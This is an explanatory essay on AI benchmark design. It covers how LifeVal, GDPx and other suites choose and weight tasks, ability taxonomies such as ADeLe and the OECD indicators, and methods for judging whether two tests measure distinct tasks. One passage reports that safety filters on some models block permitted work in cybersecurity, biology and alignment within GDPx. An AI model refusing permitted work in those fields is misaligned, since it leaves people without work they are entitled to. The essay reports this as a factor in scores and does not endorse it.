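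The finished benchmark has 169 equally weighted tasks. In a post on a Korean developers' forum, *OpenAI, 사람의 일상 과제를 대신 처리하는 능력을 재기 위한 LifeVal 벤치마크*, 박정환 (2026) extracted the scores from OpenAI's charts.

| Model | Release | Average reward |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | December 2025 | 49.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | March 2026 | 73.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | April 2026 | 77.4% |
| GPT-5.6 | July 2026 | 80.0% |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | 80.6% |

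The gains have shrunk from about 24 points to 0.6, so LifeVal may be close to saturation for these models. At their highest effort settings, GPT-5.6 and Astra score about the same (82.6% and 82.5%), although Astra costs roughly twice as much per attempt. The highest achievable score is hard to estimate without a human baseline or an estimate of errors in the rubrics.

Astra's average reward of 80.6% is not necessarily the share of tasks it completed. OpenAI's announcement doesn't define the reward, and 박정환 points out that it may include partial credit. With partial credit, a model could earn 80% on every grocery order by forgetting one item in five, without completing any of the orders.

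ETV Bharat's *OpenAI ने लॉन्च किया LifeVal* (2026) lists scores for five example tasks, from 90.4% for planning meals for a parent with diabetes to 100% for finding a family a new home. Their average is 95.6%, 15 points above Astra's overall score, so these examples are not typical of the whole benchmark.

OpenAI has used LifeVal for a year to guide improvements to its models, so part of the rise in scores may reflect work on these kinds of task. Outsiders can't check how far the improvement extends to other tasks. IT之家's *OpenAI 发布 LifeVal 基准* notes that OpenAI has not released the full task set, the scoring code or the margins of error. The known examples are also closely tied to American life, such as a Texas application for food assistance and a review of answers to the US law school admission test, so they provide little evidence of how well a model would handle a benefits office in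 Seoul, for example.

### Housework

LifeVal covers the parts of domestic life that happen on a screen, such as filling an online grocery cart, but not physical tasks such as putting the food in the fridge. Most of the two hours of daily housework in Pew Research Center's figures is presumably physical, so even a model with a perfect LifeVal score would not save people most of that time.

BEHAVIOR-1K, the simulation of household chores, covers some of the rest. Its designers also surveyed people, asking what they would want a robot to do for them, and used the answers to choose 1,000 activities. This is a better basis than choosing tasks that are easy to set up in a laboratory, such as picking up blocks rather than cleaning a bathroom. But people may ask for help with the chores they dislike, which are not always the ones that take the most time or matter most to someone who is ill or disabled.

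The best result in the 2025 robot competition was 12.4% of tasks. This isn't directly comparable to LifeVal's 80.6%, because it counts only complete successes and comes from a different kind of system. Still, the gap is so large that a claim about AI and "everyday tasks" means little unless readers know whether the tasks are physical.

### Lists for single professions

Designers of a benchmark for one profession can ask its members about their work. For LifeSciBench, OpenAI surveyed working life scientists about the workflows they use most often and grouped the answers into seven categories, including handling evidence, designing experiments and products, and communicating results. The benchmark had 173 contributing scientists and 453 expert reviewers, and its rubrics contain 19,020 criteria. O*NET's general activities would not have produced such specific categories, but the method is expensive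 and OpenAI would have to repeat it for every profession.

Artificial Analysis builds six indexes for particular fields, mostly by reusing the same tests with different weights. Its *Capability Indexes Methodology* bases each weight on how often a capability appears in the field's real tasks, using a list of work activities like O*NET's. The table groups the weights by test.

| Index | Office assignments (AA-Briefcase) | Factual questions (AA-Omniscience) | Expert exam questions (HLE-Diamond) | Business software (AutomationBench-AA) | Long documents | Science and coding |
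|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finance and accounting | 30% | 40% | 15% | 10% | 5% | 0% |
| Strategy and operations | 30% | 30% | 0% | 35% | 5% | 0% |
| Legal | 25% | 45% | 15% | 5% | 10% | 0% |
| Healthcare and medical | 25% | 35% | 10% | 15% | 15% | 0% |
| Engineering | 15% | 30% | 20% | 0% | 0% | 35% |
| Economics | 30% | 30% | 25% | 0% | 15% | 0% |

The legal and finance indexes put 90% of their weight on the same tests in the same proportions. They differ mainly in their factual questions, which cover statutes and legal procedure in the legal index and accounting and investments in the finance index. A model that knows little law should lose points on the legal index, but none of the tests in that index consists only of legal work.

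Artificial Analysis says the office assignments cover case management for lawyers, and patient-record and pharmacy workflows for health care. Both descriptions refer to the same 91 assignments, and it isn't clear how many come from a law firm or a hospital. The indexes are a reasonable way to decide which models a law firm should try first, but they are much weaker evidence that a model can do legal work. The model that leads the legal index almost certainly scored zero on the legal tasks in GDPx.

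### The choice of weights

Suppose an AI system scores 20% on care work, 40% on retail work and 90% on software work. Its overall score depends on what each field's share represents. These scores and the shares in the next table are invented.

| Weights | Care | Retail | Software | Overall score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | 33.3% | 33.3% | 33.3% | 50% |
| Share of employment | 60% | 30% | 10% | 33% |
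| Share of wages | 20% | 30% | 50% | 61% |

With employment shares, for example, the calculation is 0.6 × 20 + 0.3 × 40 + 0.1 × 90 = 33. The system and the tests are the same in every row.

Weights can also change which of two systems scores higher. A second system that scores 50%, 50% and 30% gets 43% with equal weights, 48% with employment weights and 40% with wage weights. It beats the first system by 15 points if each worker counts equally, but loses by 21 points if each dollar of wages counts equally. Both rankings are valid for what they measure.

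Employment weights fit a question about what AI could mean for the typical worker. Wage weights better reflect the money at stake, so they suit an investor or someone estimating economic effects. Both give no weight to unpaid care and housework. Weights based on time use would include them, but would give almost no weight to rare but important tasks, such as a yearly application for food assistance. For an organisation choosing a system, its own log of hours is a better source of weights than any of these.

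GDPval, GDPx and LifeVal use outside evidence mainly to choose their tasks, and the evidence has little effect on how much each task counts. GDPval has the same number of tasks for every occupation, GDPx weights every field equally, and LifeVal weights every task equally. Nobody has weighted the tasks by how often people do them, so a headline such as "80% on everyday tasks" does not describe a share of everyday life, though it can easily sound as if it does.

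Equal weights have a statistical advantage when each occupation has few tasks. GDPval's published set has only five per occupation. If wage weights gave one very large occupation a fifth of the total score, each of its five tasks would count for four points out of 100. Designers who want realistic weights therefore need more tasks in the heavily weighted occupations, which for GDPval means more experts and more hour-long comparisons.

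Leaving a field out of a benchmark amounts to giving it a weight of zero. In GDPx, the safety filters on some models block work in cybersecurity, biology and alignment. A model whose filters blocked everything in those three fields could score at most 8/11, or 73%, however capable it was. Kan and colleagues also publish a second ranking that leaves out those fields and gives partial credit in law and finance, and they think either ranking is defensible. The full ranking is more useful to a biology laboratory choosing a tool, because refusals would limit its work. The second ranking is a better guide to how capable the underlying model is, although it leaves out three fields where high ability could be dangerous.

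Publishing the score for each field lets readers apply their own weights. From the 20%, 40% and 90%, they can calculate all three averages and see that the system fails at most care work, which they couldn't tell from the 61% alone.

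## How are task lists drawn from human abilities?

Tests drawn from one occupation give little evidence about other occupations. Some researchers therefore start from abilities that people use in many kinds of task, such as memory, planning or hearing, and choose tests for each. They reason that a system with an ability should do well on other tasks that need it.

In *Identifying artificial intelligence capabilities*, Hernández-Orallo argues that success at one task is a poor guide to what else an AI system can do. Computers were better than people at chess by the late 1990s, but they took about 20 more years and a completely different approach to match people at Go. He distinguishes skills, such as programming in Python, from abilities, which let people or machines acquire skills.

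### Linking work to benchmarks

In *Measuring the occupational impact of AI*, Tolan, Pesole and colleagues (2021) used 14 abilities to connect work tasks with AI benchmarks, which are hard to match directly. They linked 328 benchmarks to 59 tasks taken from O*NET and two surveys of workers, with data on how much each of 119 occupations involves those tasks. Very few people play Go professionally, for example, but a program needs memory, learning and planning to play it well, and some jobs need the same abilities.

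The 14 abilities are memory, sensorimotor interaction, vision, hearing, attention and search, planning, comprehension and expression, communication, emotion and self-control, navigation, learning and abstraction, quantitative and logical reasoning, modelling other minds, and metacognition (judging one's own knowledge and limits). The list combines categories from human psychology, animal cognition and AI. Its designers kept two abilities separate if a person, animal or machine could conceivably master one and fail at the other, which is close to the test for whether two tasks are distinct.

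Six annotators marked the abilities that each work task requires. They discussed the results and repeated the exercise. An ability counted if at least two of them had chosen it.

| Work task | Abilities it requires, with the number of annotators who chose each |
|---|---|
| Calculate prices, costs or budgets | Reasoning (6) |
| Write letters, memos or e-mails | Comprehension and expression (6), communication (6) |
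| Carrying or moving heavy loads | Sensorimotor interaction (6), navigation (6), attention (2) |
| Resolving conflicts and negotiating | Communication (6), emotion and self-control (6), modelling other minds (6), comprehension and expression (5), metacognition (4), planning (3), reasoning (2) |
| Standing | None |

The low threshold makes some tasks look more demanding than most annotators thought. If an ability needed at least four votes to count, negotiating would require five abilities instead of seven. Standing requires none of the 14 abilities, so no benchmark could be linked to it, although many jobs involve standing for hours.

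AI researchers then marked the abilities that each benchmark requires. Tolan and colleagues found very intense research on vision, hearing and sensorimotor interaction, but the work tasks that need these abilities take up comparatively little labour in advanced economies. They measured research effort, not how well systems performed. As Hernández-Orallo explains, 90% on ImageNet can't be averaged with 570 points in Pac-Man, and the two scores usually came from different systems.

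The middle layer of abilities can link AI research to work that has no benchmark of its own, which direct mappings like Hudson's can't do. But the link is weaker, because a program that plans well in Go may be useless in a contract dispute, even though Go and negotiation may both require planning.

### How ADeLe rates a question

ADeLe (annotated demand levels) rates how much individual test questions demand of whoever answers them. Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025) wrote a rubric for each of its 18 scales in *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power*. Eleven scales cover cognitive abilities and five cover fields of knowledge. The other two measure how unusual the question is and how long it would take a competent person. Each scale runs from 0 (no demand) to 5+.

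One example from Zhou and colleagues is the Sally-Anne test. Sally puts a marble in a basket and leaves, and Anne moves it to a box. To predict where Sally will look, the solver has to understand that she still believes the marble is in the basket. They suggest that this test might rate 4 for modelling other minds and 0 for quantitative reasoning. A puzzle about what follows from "all A are B" and "some B are C" might rate 4 for logical reasoning and 0 for modelling other minds.

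Tests are often made harder by combining several easy tasks in one question, and the scale for time accounts for this. Suppose a question contains ten simple additions and counts as correct only if all ten are right. A model is more likely to fail because one mistake is enough, as in Humanity's First Exam and the three-clock test of image generators. The question takes longer, but its rating for quantitative reasoning stays the same. A separate measure records how hard it is to guess the answer, so a multiple-choice question with four options gets 75%.

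Zhou and colleagues had GPT-4o rate 16,108 questions from 20 benchmarks on all 18 scales. They also had five people rate a sample and agree on a level for each question. GPT-4o's ratings correlated with the agreed levels at 0.86 on average, which is good evidence that people can understand the scales. But GPT-4o was also one of the 15 models they tested, and a model may misjudge what a question demands if it can't answer it.

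### From ratings to a profile

Zhou and colleagues measure a model's ability on a scale by fitting a curve to its success rate at each level of demand. The ability is the level at which the model succeeds half the time. For each level, they leave out questions that make a higher demand on any other scale, since the model might fail those because of the other demand.

Llama-3.1-405B, a language model from Meta, has an ability of 4.3 on knowledge of natural sciences. It correctly answered 62% of the 3,785 questions used for that estimate. If an evaluator repeated the level 5 questions 500 times, the model's average score would fall below 40%, but its ability would still be 4.3, because its success rate at each level would not change.

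The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) uses a similar curve but estimates each benchmark's difficulty from the scores of many models. ADeLe's difficulty levels come from the rubrics, so adding a new model doesn't change the ability scores of earlier ones.

The 18 abilities form a profile, which evaluators can compare with the demands of a new question. In an example with four scales, a model has abilities of 1, 2, 4 and 2, and a question demands 0, 4, 1 and 0. The model will probably fail despite its strength on the third scale, because the question demands 4 on the second scale and the model's ability there is only 2.

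### How well the ratings predict success

In their main test of prediction, Zhou and colleagues trained a small statistical model for each language model. Each small model learned from the question ratings and the language model's past results, then estimated the language model's chance of success on questions the small model hadn't seen. They compared these small models with a language model trained to make the same predictions from the text of the questions.

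The results use AUROC. This is the probability that the predictor gave a higher chance of success to a random question the model answered correctly than to a random question it got wrong. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1.

| Questions to predict | From ratings, average for 15 models | From question text, average for 15 models | From ratings, GPT-4o | From ratings, OpenAI's o1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
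| New questions from familiar tasks | 0.84 | 0.84 | 0.88 | 0.85 |
| Questions from unseen tasks | 0.81 | 0.79 | 0.85 | 0.81 |
| Questions from unseen benchmarks | 0.75 | 0.69 | 0.83 | 0.71 |

The averages give more weight to stronger models. The ratings do no better than the question text on familiar tasks, but they hold up better on unseen benchmarks, which matters more when choosing a model for a new purpose. Once the questions have been rated, the ratings also take much less computation to use. Training the predictor took four seconds on a laptop processor, while training the language model took 300 hours on a graphics processor.

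Predictions are less accurate for the stronger reasoning models. Zhou and colleagues attribute this partly to a shortage of extremely hard questions. o1 answered 84% of the questions correctly, so there were few failures to learn from. Today's models are much stronger, so the same questions would probably show even less about where they fail.

*ADeLe*, a summary by Microsoft, one of the organisations behind the study, reports about 88% accuracy in predicting how models such as GPT-4o perform on new tasks. That figure probably comes from the AUROC of 0.88 for predictions about GPT-4o, which measures ranking and is for familiar tasks. Accuracy would also be a poor measure here, because predicting that o1 would answer every question correctly would be right 84% of the time.

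### Abilities with few benchmarks

The ratings also show which abilities benchmarks neglect. Zhou and colleagues chose their 20 benchmarks mainly from the 2024 proceedings of AI conferences, aiming for a representative selection. Most of these benchmarks require neither modelling other minds nor reasoning about space and physical objects. Only about 300 questions, 2% of the total, were available for modelling other minds, although all six of Tolan and colleagues' annotators thought negotiating required this ability. The benchmarks also generally demanded little verbal expression.

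Some benchmarks don't match their labels. A set of Chinese civil service exam questions meant to test logical reasoning also depends considerably on several other abilities. Three tests of reasoning about time have such a narrow range of difficulty that they can't measure much improvement. Sorting benchmarks by the ability in their name, as many radar charts do, can therefore give a misleading profile.

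These gaps apply only to text. The first version of ADeLe leaves out hearing, navigation and robotics, so its profiles provide no evidence about several abilities on Tolan and colleagues' list.

### The OECD's levels

The AI Capability Indicators, published by the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) in 2025, cover nine areas: language; creativity; problem solving; social interaction; critical thinking and metacognition; knowledge, learning and memory; vision; manipulation; and robotic intelligence.

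ECI and the Artificial Analysis index leave out two physical abilities, manipulation and robotic intelligence. The OECD's companion report, *OECD AI Capability Indicators Technical Report* (Bortolaso, 2025), has a tenth indicator, consciousness.

Each area has five levels, with the hardest capabilities for AI at the top. According to APO, an Australian policy library, each level describes what systems can do accurately and consistently. An expert group compares the best systems with these descriptions and picks a level. It also explains its choice and what systems would need to do to reach the next level. Its published ratings describe AI in November 2024, so they are now badly out of date.

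Experts can rate an area that has no good benchmark, and they can disregard a high score they think is misleading. But readers have to trust the experts' judgement, and a single level can hide a lot of variation. A five-step scale works best if a system that can do the harder things can also do the easier ones. That is often true of people, but some models that did well on MMMU's university-level questions about images misread most of ClockBench's clocks. An expert who focused on MMMU would probably choose a higher level for vision than one who focused on ClockBench.

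The OECD calls the indicators a beta version and wants AI researchers and psychologists to help refine them. It has also started linking the indicators to occupations, according to Digital Watch's *New OECD measure compares AI and job capabilities*.

### An ability-based definition of AGI

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means AI that is as capable as people across a wide range of tasks, but there is no agreed test for it. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) defines it as AI that is at least as versatile and capable in its thinking as a well-educated adult. This definition is much broader than MMLU, an earlier benchmark also led by Dan Hendrycks, which tested mostly academic knowledge.

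Hendrycks and colleagues base their task list on the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, a model of human abilities that psychologists developed from over a century of test results. The theory has three levels, with general intelligence at the top, broad abilities such as visual processing in the middle, and many narrow abilities at the bottom. They adapt the broad abilities into ten, each worth 10% of the total, and divide these into narrower ones. General knowledge, for example, has five parts worth 2% each: common sense, science, social science, history and culture.

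| Ability | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8% | 9% |
| Reading and writing | 6% | 10% |
| Mathematics | 4% | 10% |
| Reasoning about new problems | 0% | 7% |
| Working memory | 2% | 4% |
| Storing long-term memories | 0% | 0% |
| Retrieving long-term memories | 4% | 4% |
| Visual processing | 0% | 4% |
| Auditory processing | 0% | 6% |
| Speed | 3% | 3% |
| **Total** | **27%** | **57%** |

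GPT-4 and GPT-5 both scored zero on storing long-term memories. This ability includes learning someone's preferences and applying them in later conversations, or recalling the gist of a film after a delay. Language benchmarks with one prompt and one answer don't test it. GPT-5 matched GPT-4's score on retrieving memories, which includes avoiding invented facts.

The equal weights are a choice, as in GDPval and LifeVal. Zhou and colleagues consider working memory and processing speed not very insightful categories for AI. Without those two, GPT-5 would score 50 out of 80 (63%) and GPT-4 would score 22 out of 80 (28%). Removing them changes the totals by only a few points, so the finding that GPT-5 is much more capable than GPT-4 but far from 100% still holds.

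Hendrycks and colleagues describe their definition as a collection of tasks, not a dataset. Anyone can check by hand whether a system can do the tasks, using the best tests available at the time, so models can't saturate the definition just by learning one set of questions. But two evaluators could choose different tests and get different totals for the same model.

*A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (2026) lists 16 broad abilities from the psychological literature, including smell, touch and physical movement. Hendrycks and colleagues leave touch and motor skills out of their definition because they want to measure the mind, not its sensors and limbs. A system could therefore score 100% without being able to pick up a cup. They also say that the score doesn't directly predict which jobs AI will automate.

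A well-educated adult might not score 100%. Many educated people would miss at least one of the sample questions, which cover the Guardian Council in Iran, the shape of a sulfur tetrafluoride molecule and the use of contrapposto in ancient sculpture. A human baseline would show whether a typical educated adult could get a full score or only someone unusually good at everything.

### Google DeepMind's framework

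In March 2026, Google DeepMind published a framework that includes human baselines and divides general intelligence into ten faculties: perception, generation, attention, learning, memory, reasoning, metacognition, executive functions, problem solving and social cognition (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026). The framework is closer to a plan for a benchmark suite than a finished suite, since *Measuring progress toward AGI* (Burnell and Kelly, 2026) announced it along with a Kaggle competition to build tests for it.

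Evaluators would test a system on tasks for each faculty, give the same tasks to a demographically representative sample of people, and see where the system falls in the range of human results. This is more informative than comparing a system with the average person, because it shows what share of people the system outperforms. Hernández-Orallo also recommends using the distribution of human results.

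Ranking a model against people can exaggerate small weaknesses on tasks that most people find easy. If nearly everyone scores between 90% and 100% on a clock-reading test, a model that scores 88% would rank below almost everyone, although it is only slightly worse. On a difficult mathematics test, the same score might put it above almost everyone.

DeepMind's list has no separate category for speed or mathematics, which together make up a fifth of Hendrycks and colleagues' score. It gives metacognition and social cognition their own categories, while Hendrycks and colleagues treat understanding other people's mental states as one part of reasoning. A model that was very poor at judging other people's intentions would therefore fail an entire category on DeepMind's list but lose at most a few points on Hendrycks and colleagues' score. Burnell and Kelly describe the importance of their ten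 abilities as a hypothesis, which seems right, since two groups drew on the same psychological research and arrived at different lists.

### Do machine abilities divide the same way?

Psychologists identified the broad abilities in the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory partly by finding groups of tests on which the same people tend to do well. These groups describe how people differ from each other, and AI systems may differ in other ways. Hernández-Orallo explains that two quite different abilities may fall into one category only because they occur together in humans. Similar abilities may also fall into separate categories because they depend on different parts of the human brain or different genes.

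Clock reading illustrates the first problem. Someone who can interpret university-level diagrams can almost certainly read a clock, so a test of human vision can treat these as one ability with little loss. Some models can interpret such diagrams but can't read clocks, so testing their vision only with diagrams would be very misleading about whether they can read clocks.

A test can also measure one thing in people and another in machines. Hernández-Orallo points out that AI systems have excelled at types of IQ problem while being unable to do anything else, because their developers built them for those problems. This objection is weaker for today's general-purpose models, which can take every test with the same weights, but developers can still train them on questions like those in the test. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026), an audit of definitions of AGI, concludes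 that it is still an open question whether items adapted from human tests measure the same property in machines as in people, and that even strong research on humans can't settle it.

Hendrycks and colleagues justify using human categories by arguing that people are the only existing example of general intelligence. This is a good reason to use those categories to define human-level AI. If the question is whether an AI can do what an educated person can, the list should contain what educated people can do, even if a machine does it differently. But their argument gives no reason to expect that a model's score for reasoning, for example, will predict how it does on an untested reasoning task.

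Another reply is to draw on more than human psychology, as the designers of the 14-ability list did. They included ideas from research on animals and AI, and left out processing speed because they didn't consider it a proper ability. Their rule for separating abilities is sensible but hard to apply consistently. Models have mastered diagrams but failed at clocks, so a strict reading would split vision into many abilities. The designers also wanted a manageable number of abilities, which limited how far they could follow the rule.

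Zhou and colleagues have the most convincing reply, because evidence could have refuted it. Their scales describe what a question demands, without implying that a model solves it the way a person would. If the categories were useless for machines, the ratings should not predict which questions a model gets right. They do, even on benchmarks the predictor was not trained on, though far from perfectly.

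That result supports the scales as a whole more than it supports each category. Zhou and colleagues found that six of the scales predict about as well as the full set, so some categories may add little. The ratings could also work partly because they track a question's overall difficulty. Researchers can instead derive categories from models' scores, but Zhou and colleagues warn that categories found this way have changed within months as new models were added.

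## When do two tests measure distinct tasks?

No one can test every system, including those that don't exist yet, to see whether success on one task guarantees success on another. Evaluators therefore use four kinds of indirect evidence to judge whether two tasks are distinct.

| Evidence | Two tasks count as distinct if | What an evaluator needs |
|---|---|---|
| Description | A taxonomy puts them in different categories | A taxonomy |
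| Procedure | They take different sequences of steps | A correct solution to each task |
| Transfer | Learning one does little to help a system learn the other | Systems that researchers can train |
| Scores | They rank systems differently | Many systems' scores on both |

### Description

Task descriptions are the easiest evidence to collect because they don't require running any system, and they are the only evidence available for tasks that don't have a test yet. But whether two tasks count as distinct then depends on the taxonomy and how finely it divides them. In O*NET, "Evaluate student work" and "Monitor student performance" are separate activities, although a teacher marking homework does both at once. Benchmark designers likewise disagree about whether walking and running are different tasks for a simulated body.

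Tests with different names can measure similar tasks. Alien and Ms. Pacman are separate games in the usual set of 57 Atari games, and both count towards the average score. *Atari-5* compared the scores of learning methods across the whole set and found that these two games were the most strongly correlated pair. This makes sense because both are maze games with very similar rules that differ mainly in their graphics. Sorting the games by genre would have grouped them together, and games of the same genre did often have similar patterns of scores. But someone has to know which features of a game matter before choosing the categories.

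### Procedure

Some agent benchmarks include a correct solution to each task, so their tasks can be compared in more detail. In τ²-Bench, a model handles requests from simulated airline, retail and telecom customers, and each task comes with a correct series of tool calls, such as looking up a reservation and then cancelling it. *A Matter of TASTE* (Keren, Calderon and colleagues, 2026) defines coverage by the order of the tools and ignores the customer's story. Requests from a passenger whose wedding was cancelled and one whose meeting has moved count as the same task if the agent has to call the same tools in the same order.

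Keren and colleagues measure how different two sequences are by counting the changes needed to turn one into the other. Replacing a tool counts as 0.33 if the new tool has a similar function, 0.66 if it has a different function but is of the same type, and 1 if it is of another type. The main types are tools that read data and tools that change it. Adding or removing a step also counts as 1.

For example, one customer needs the agent to search for a direct flight and book it, while another needs it to search for a flight with one stop, cancel a reservation and send a refund certificate. The two searches differ by 0.33, booking and cancelling differ by 0.66, and the extra step adds 1, so the distance is 1.99. Without the weights, each difference would count as 1 and the distance would be 3.

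Benchmark designers usually write a scenario first and then work out which tools it requires, so the mix of tool sequences depends on the scenarios they think of. Keren and colleagues reverse the order with a program called TASTE, which samples sequences of tools. A language model judges which ones could plausibly solve a real request. TASTE then groups 2,000 candidates by distance and picks a typical sequence from each group. Finally, language models write a customer and database records to fit each chosen sequence. The table compares the result, τᶜ-Bench, with a corrected version of the original tasks.

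| | Airline, original | Airline, new | Retail, original | Retail, new | Telecom, original | Telecom, new |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks | 50 | 50 | 114 | 114 | 114 | 114 |
| Different sequences | 30 | 50 | 75 | 114 | 94 | 114 |
| Average length | 2.84 | 11.36 | 4.82 | 10.66 | 4.53 | 6.50 |
| Average distance between sequences | 3.76 | 8.42 | 4.89 | 7.07 | 4.32 | 5.50 |
| Share of short runs of tools that are unique | 0.37 | 0.78 | 0.39 | 0.65 | 0.38 | 0.71 |

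The first comparison is the clearest. The original 50 airline tasks used only 30 different sequences, so many were repeats by this definition. The increase in average distance is weaker evidence, because long sequences have more room to differ. Dividing the distance by the average length gives 1.3 for the original airline tasks and 0.7 for the new ones, so the new tasks differ less per step. The last row is more convincing, because the share of unique runs went up even though longer sequences usually produce more repeated runs.

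With GPT-5.2 playing the customer, Gemini 3 Flash succeeded on 82% of the original airline tasks and 56% of the new ones. The lower score doesn't show that the new tasks are distinct, because Keren and colleagues also made the customers vaguer and added misleading records, such as a fully booked flight on the right route.

A change in the ranking of agents would be better evidence. With Gemini 3 Flash playing the customer, the rank correlation between six agents' published scores on the old and new tests is about 0.3 for airline, 0.4 for retail and 0.9 for telecom. A rank correlation is 1 if two tests put the agents in the same order and about 0 if the orders are unrelated. Six agents are too few for a firm conclusion, but the telecom tasks, whose sequences grew the least, seem to measure much the same thing as before.

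Comparing procedures can also make one task look like two, or different tasks look the same. An agent that can reliably search, book and cancel can probably do them in any order, so tests that differ only in the order of these steps may need only one ability. Two bookings with identical tool calls can be very different tasks if one customer states the dates clearly and the other keeps changing them.

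### Transfer

Transfer is the extent to which learning one task helps a system learn another. Achille, Maji and colleagues (2019), in *Task2Vec*, define a simple measure of it:

transfer from A to B = (error on B after learning A − error on B without A) / error on B without A

If a system makes errors on 20% of items when it learns B from the usual starting point, and on 15% when it learns A first, the result is (15 − 20) / 20 = −25%. A negative result means that learning A first helped the system learn B.

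*Taskonomy* (Zamir, Sax and colleagues, 2018) measured transfer among 26 vision tasks, including predicting depth, finding edges and classifying scenes. Its dataset has 4 million images of indoor scenes from about 600 buildings. Every image has an answer for every task, so differences between tasks couldn't come from differences between the images.

Taskonomy trained a separate network for each task. The first part of each network, the encoder, turns an image into an internal representation, and the second part turns that representation into the answer. To test transfer, the study froze an encoder trained for one task and trained a small new second part to do another, using 8 to 120 times less data than the original networks were trained on. If the new network did well, the encoder must already have been extracting the information that the other task needs.

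Errors in depth and errors in scene labels are on different scales, so Zamir and colleagues compared encoders by how often each one won. Suppose the goal is to predict which way surfaces face, and there are three encoders, trained on lighting, edges and scene types. (The numbers here are invented.)

| Comparison | Share of test images the first encoder wins | Ratio of wins to losses |
|---|---|---|
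| Lighting against edges | 80% | 80 / 20 = 4 |
| Edges against scene types | 60% | 60 / 40 = 1.5 |
| Lighting against scene types | 86% | 86 / 14 ≈ 6 |

These ratios are consistent, since 4 × 1.5 = 6. The usefulness of lighting, edges and scene types is in the proportion 6 : 1.5 : 1, or about 71%, 18% and 12% of the total. Real ratios are seldom exactly consistent, so Zamir and colleagues use a standard method, the principal eigenvector of the table of ratios, to find a compromise. Repeating the calculation for each target task gives a table of which tasks help which.

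When Zamir and colleagues grouped tasks by how they helped with other tasks, they found four clusters: flat image features such as edges, three-dimensional shape, simple geometric quantities such as camera movement, and the meaning of a scene. A vision researcher would expect most of this, but one result is surprising. The direction of a surface can be calculated from its depth, so a network trained on depth should be a good start for predicting surface direction, yet transfer worked better from surface direction to depth. Transfer can therefore be asymmetric, and a taxonomy that puts two tasks in one category doesn't show this.

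The experiment took about 3,000 transfers and 47,886 graphics processor hours, or about five and a half years on a single processor. The results were similar with networks of different sizes and different amounts of data, and the ranking of tasks agreed well with tests on two outside datasets. Zamir and colleagues caution that their findings are in principle specific to their models and data. Networks trained on images of rooms may be a poor guide to how tasks relate in medical scans.

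Other researchers found methods that need less computation. *Representation Similarity Analysis for Efficient Task taxonomy & Transfer Learning* (2019) compares the internal representations of trained networks, without training any transfers. Achille and colleagues keep one network fixed and retrain only its last layer for each task. They then measure how much the network's predictions would change if each part of it changed slightly. This gives a list of numbers for each task, and two tasks are considered similar if their lists are similar.

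They compared this with a taxonomy, using tasks in which a network has to tell species apart. Tasks about closely related species usually had similar lists, but not always, partly because telling such species apart may require very different visual features. In clothing photographs, recognising jeans, recognising denim and recognising ripped clothes were close neighbours, although a taxonomy would list them as a garment, a material and a style. Jeans, denim and rips often appear together, so a network could do fairly well on one task by learning another, but one that identified denim by recognising jeans would fail on a denim jacket.

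Achille and colleagues also found that similarity alone doesn't predict transfer. Learning a complex task such as ImageNet often helps more than learning a simpler task closer to the target, so they adjust their measure to favour complex tasks. Researchers still use the approach for language. *Fishers for Free?* (2025) tested it for choosing which dataset to train on first, and it did better than picking the largest.

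Transfer comes closer than description or procedure to showing what a system learns from a task, but it is hard to apply to today's general-purpose models. Outsiders usually can't retrain them, and the models have already learned many tasks together. Transfer between two tasks also doesn't mean that a test of one measures ability at the other, which is what a benchmark designer needs to know. For example, learning Spanish helps people learn Italian, but a Spanish exam is a poor way to find out whether someone speaks Italian.

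### Scores

If two tests always rank systems in the same order, the second adds nothing to a comparison of those systems. Evaluators can check this with scores that developers have already published.

Suppose many models take four tests: algebra, geometry, counting objects in photographs, and reading clocks. The table gives invented correlations between the scores on each pair of tests. A correlation of 1 means that the two scores rise and fall together exactly, and 0 means that they are unrelated.

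| | Algebra | Geometry | Counting | Clocks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Algebra | 1 | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| Geometry | 0.9 | 1 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| Counting | 0.3 | 0.3 | 1 | 0.9 |
| Clocks | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.9 | 1 |

The four tests form only two strong groups. Principal component analysis makes this precise by replacing the tests with uncorrelated combinations of them, called components. Each component has an eigenvalue, the amount of variation between models that it accounts for. When each of the four tests is scaled to have a variance of 1, the eigenvalues add up to 4.

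The first component here is the average of all four tests. Its eigenvalue is the sum of any row, 1 + 0.9 + 0.3 + 0.3 = 2.5. The second is the difference between the two mathematics tests and the two vision tests, with an eigenvalue of 1 + 0.9 − 0.3 − 0.3 = 1.3. The other two are the differences within each pair, and each has an eigenvalue of 1 − 0.9 = 0.1. The effective number of dimensions is then:

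(sum of eigenvalues)² / sum of squared eigenvalues = 4² / (2.5² + 1.3² + 0.1² + 0.1²) = 16 / 7.96 ≈ 2.0

The formula would give 4 if the four tests were unrelated and 1 if they were perfectly correlated. A result of 2 fits the intuition that the list measures two things, each of them twice.

The first component accounts for 2.5 / 4 = 63% of the variation, although the example has two dimensions. A large first component therefore doesn't show that there is only one ability. The result also depends on which tests are in the list. Without the two vision tests, the effective number falls to 1.1, because the remaining tests don't measure the second dimension.

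### What real scores show

Epoch AI has compared real benchmarks in both of these ways. Across 17 benchmarks, it found a median rank correlation of 0.73. The median was 0.79 for benchmarks in the same category, such as mathematics or coding, and 0.68 for benchmarks in different categories. Epoch AI's explanation also gives these two figures the other way round, but the gap is small either way, and benchmarks that look quite different rank models in roughly the same order.

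Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* reports a principal component analysis in which the first component accounts for about half of the variation in benchmark scores. All its listed weights are positive and fairly similar, from 0.19 to 0.30, so it is close to an average of the benchmarks. This supports using a single number such as the Epoch Capabilities Index, although half of the variation is a lot to leave out.

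The second component is much smaller and only borderline significant. Models score high on it if they do well on computer tasks, such as those in OSWorld and the office work in The Agent Company, but badly on video questions, judging physics in images and very hard mathematics. The five highest-scoring models were all versions of Anthropic's Claude, so Epoch AI named the component "Claudiness". It seems to reflect what Anthropic chose to work on more than a natural division between kinds of task.

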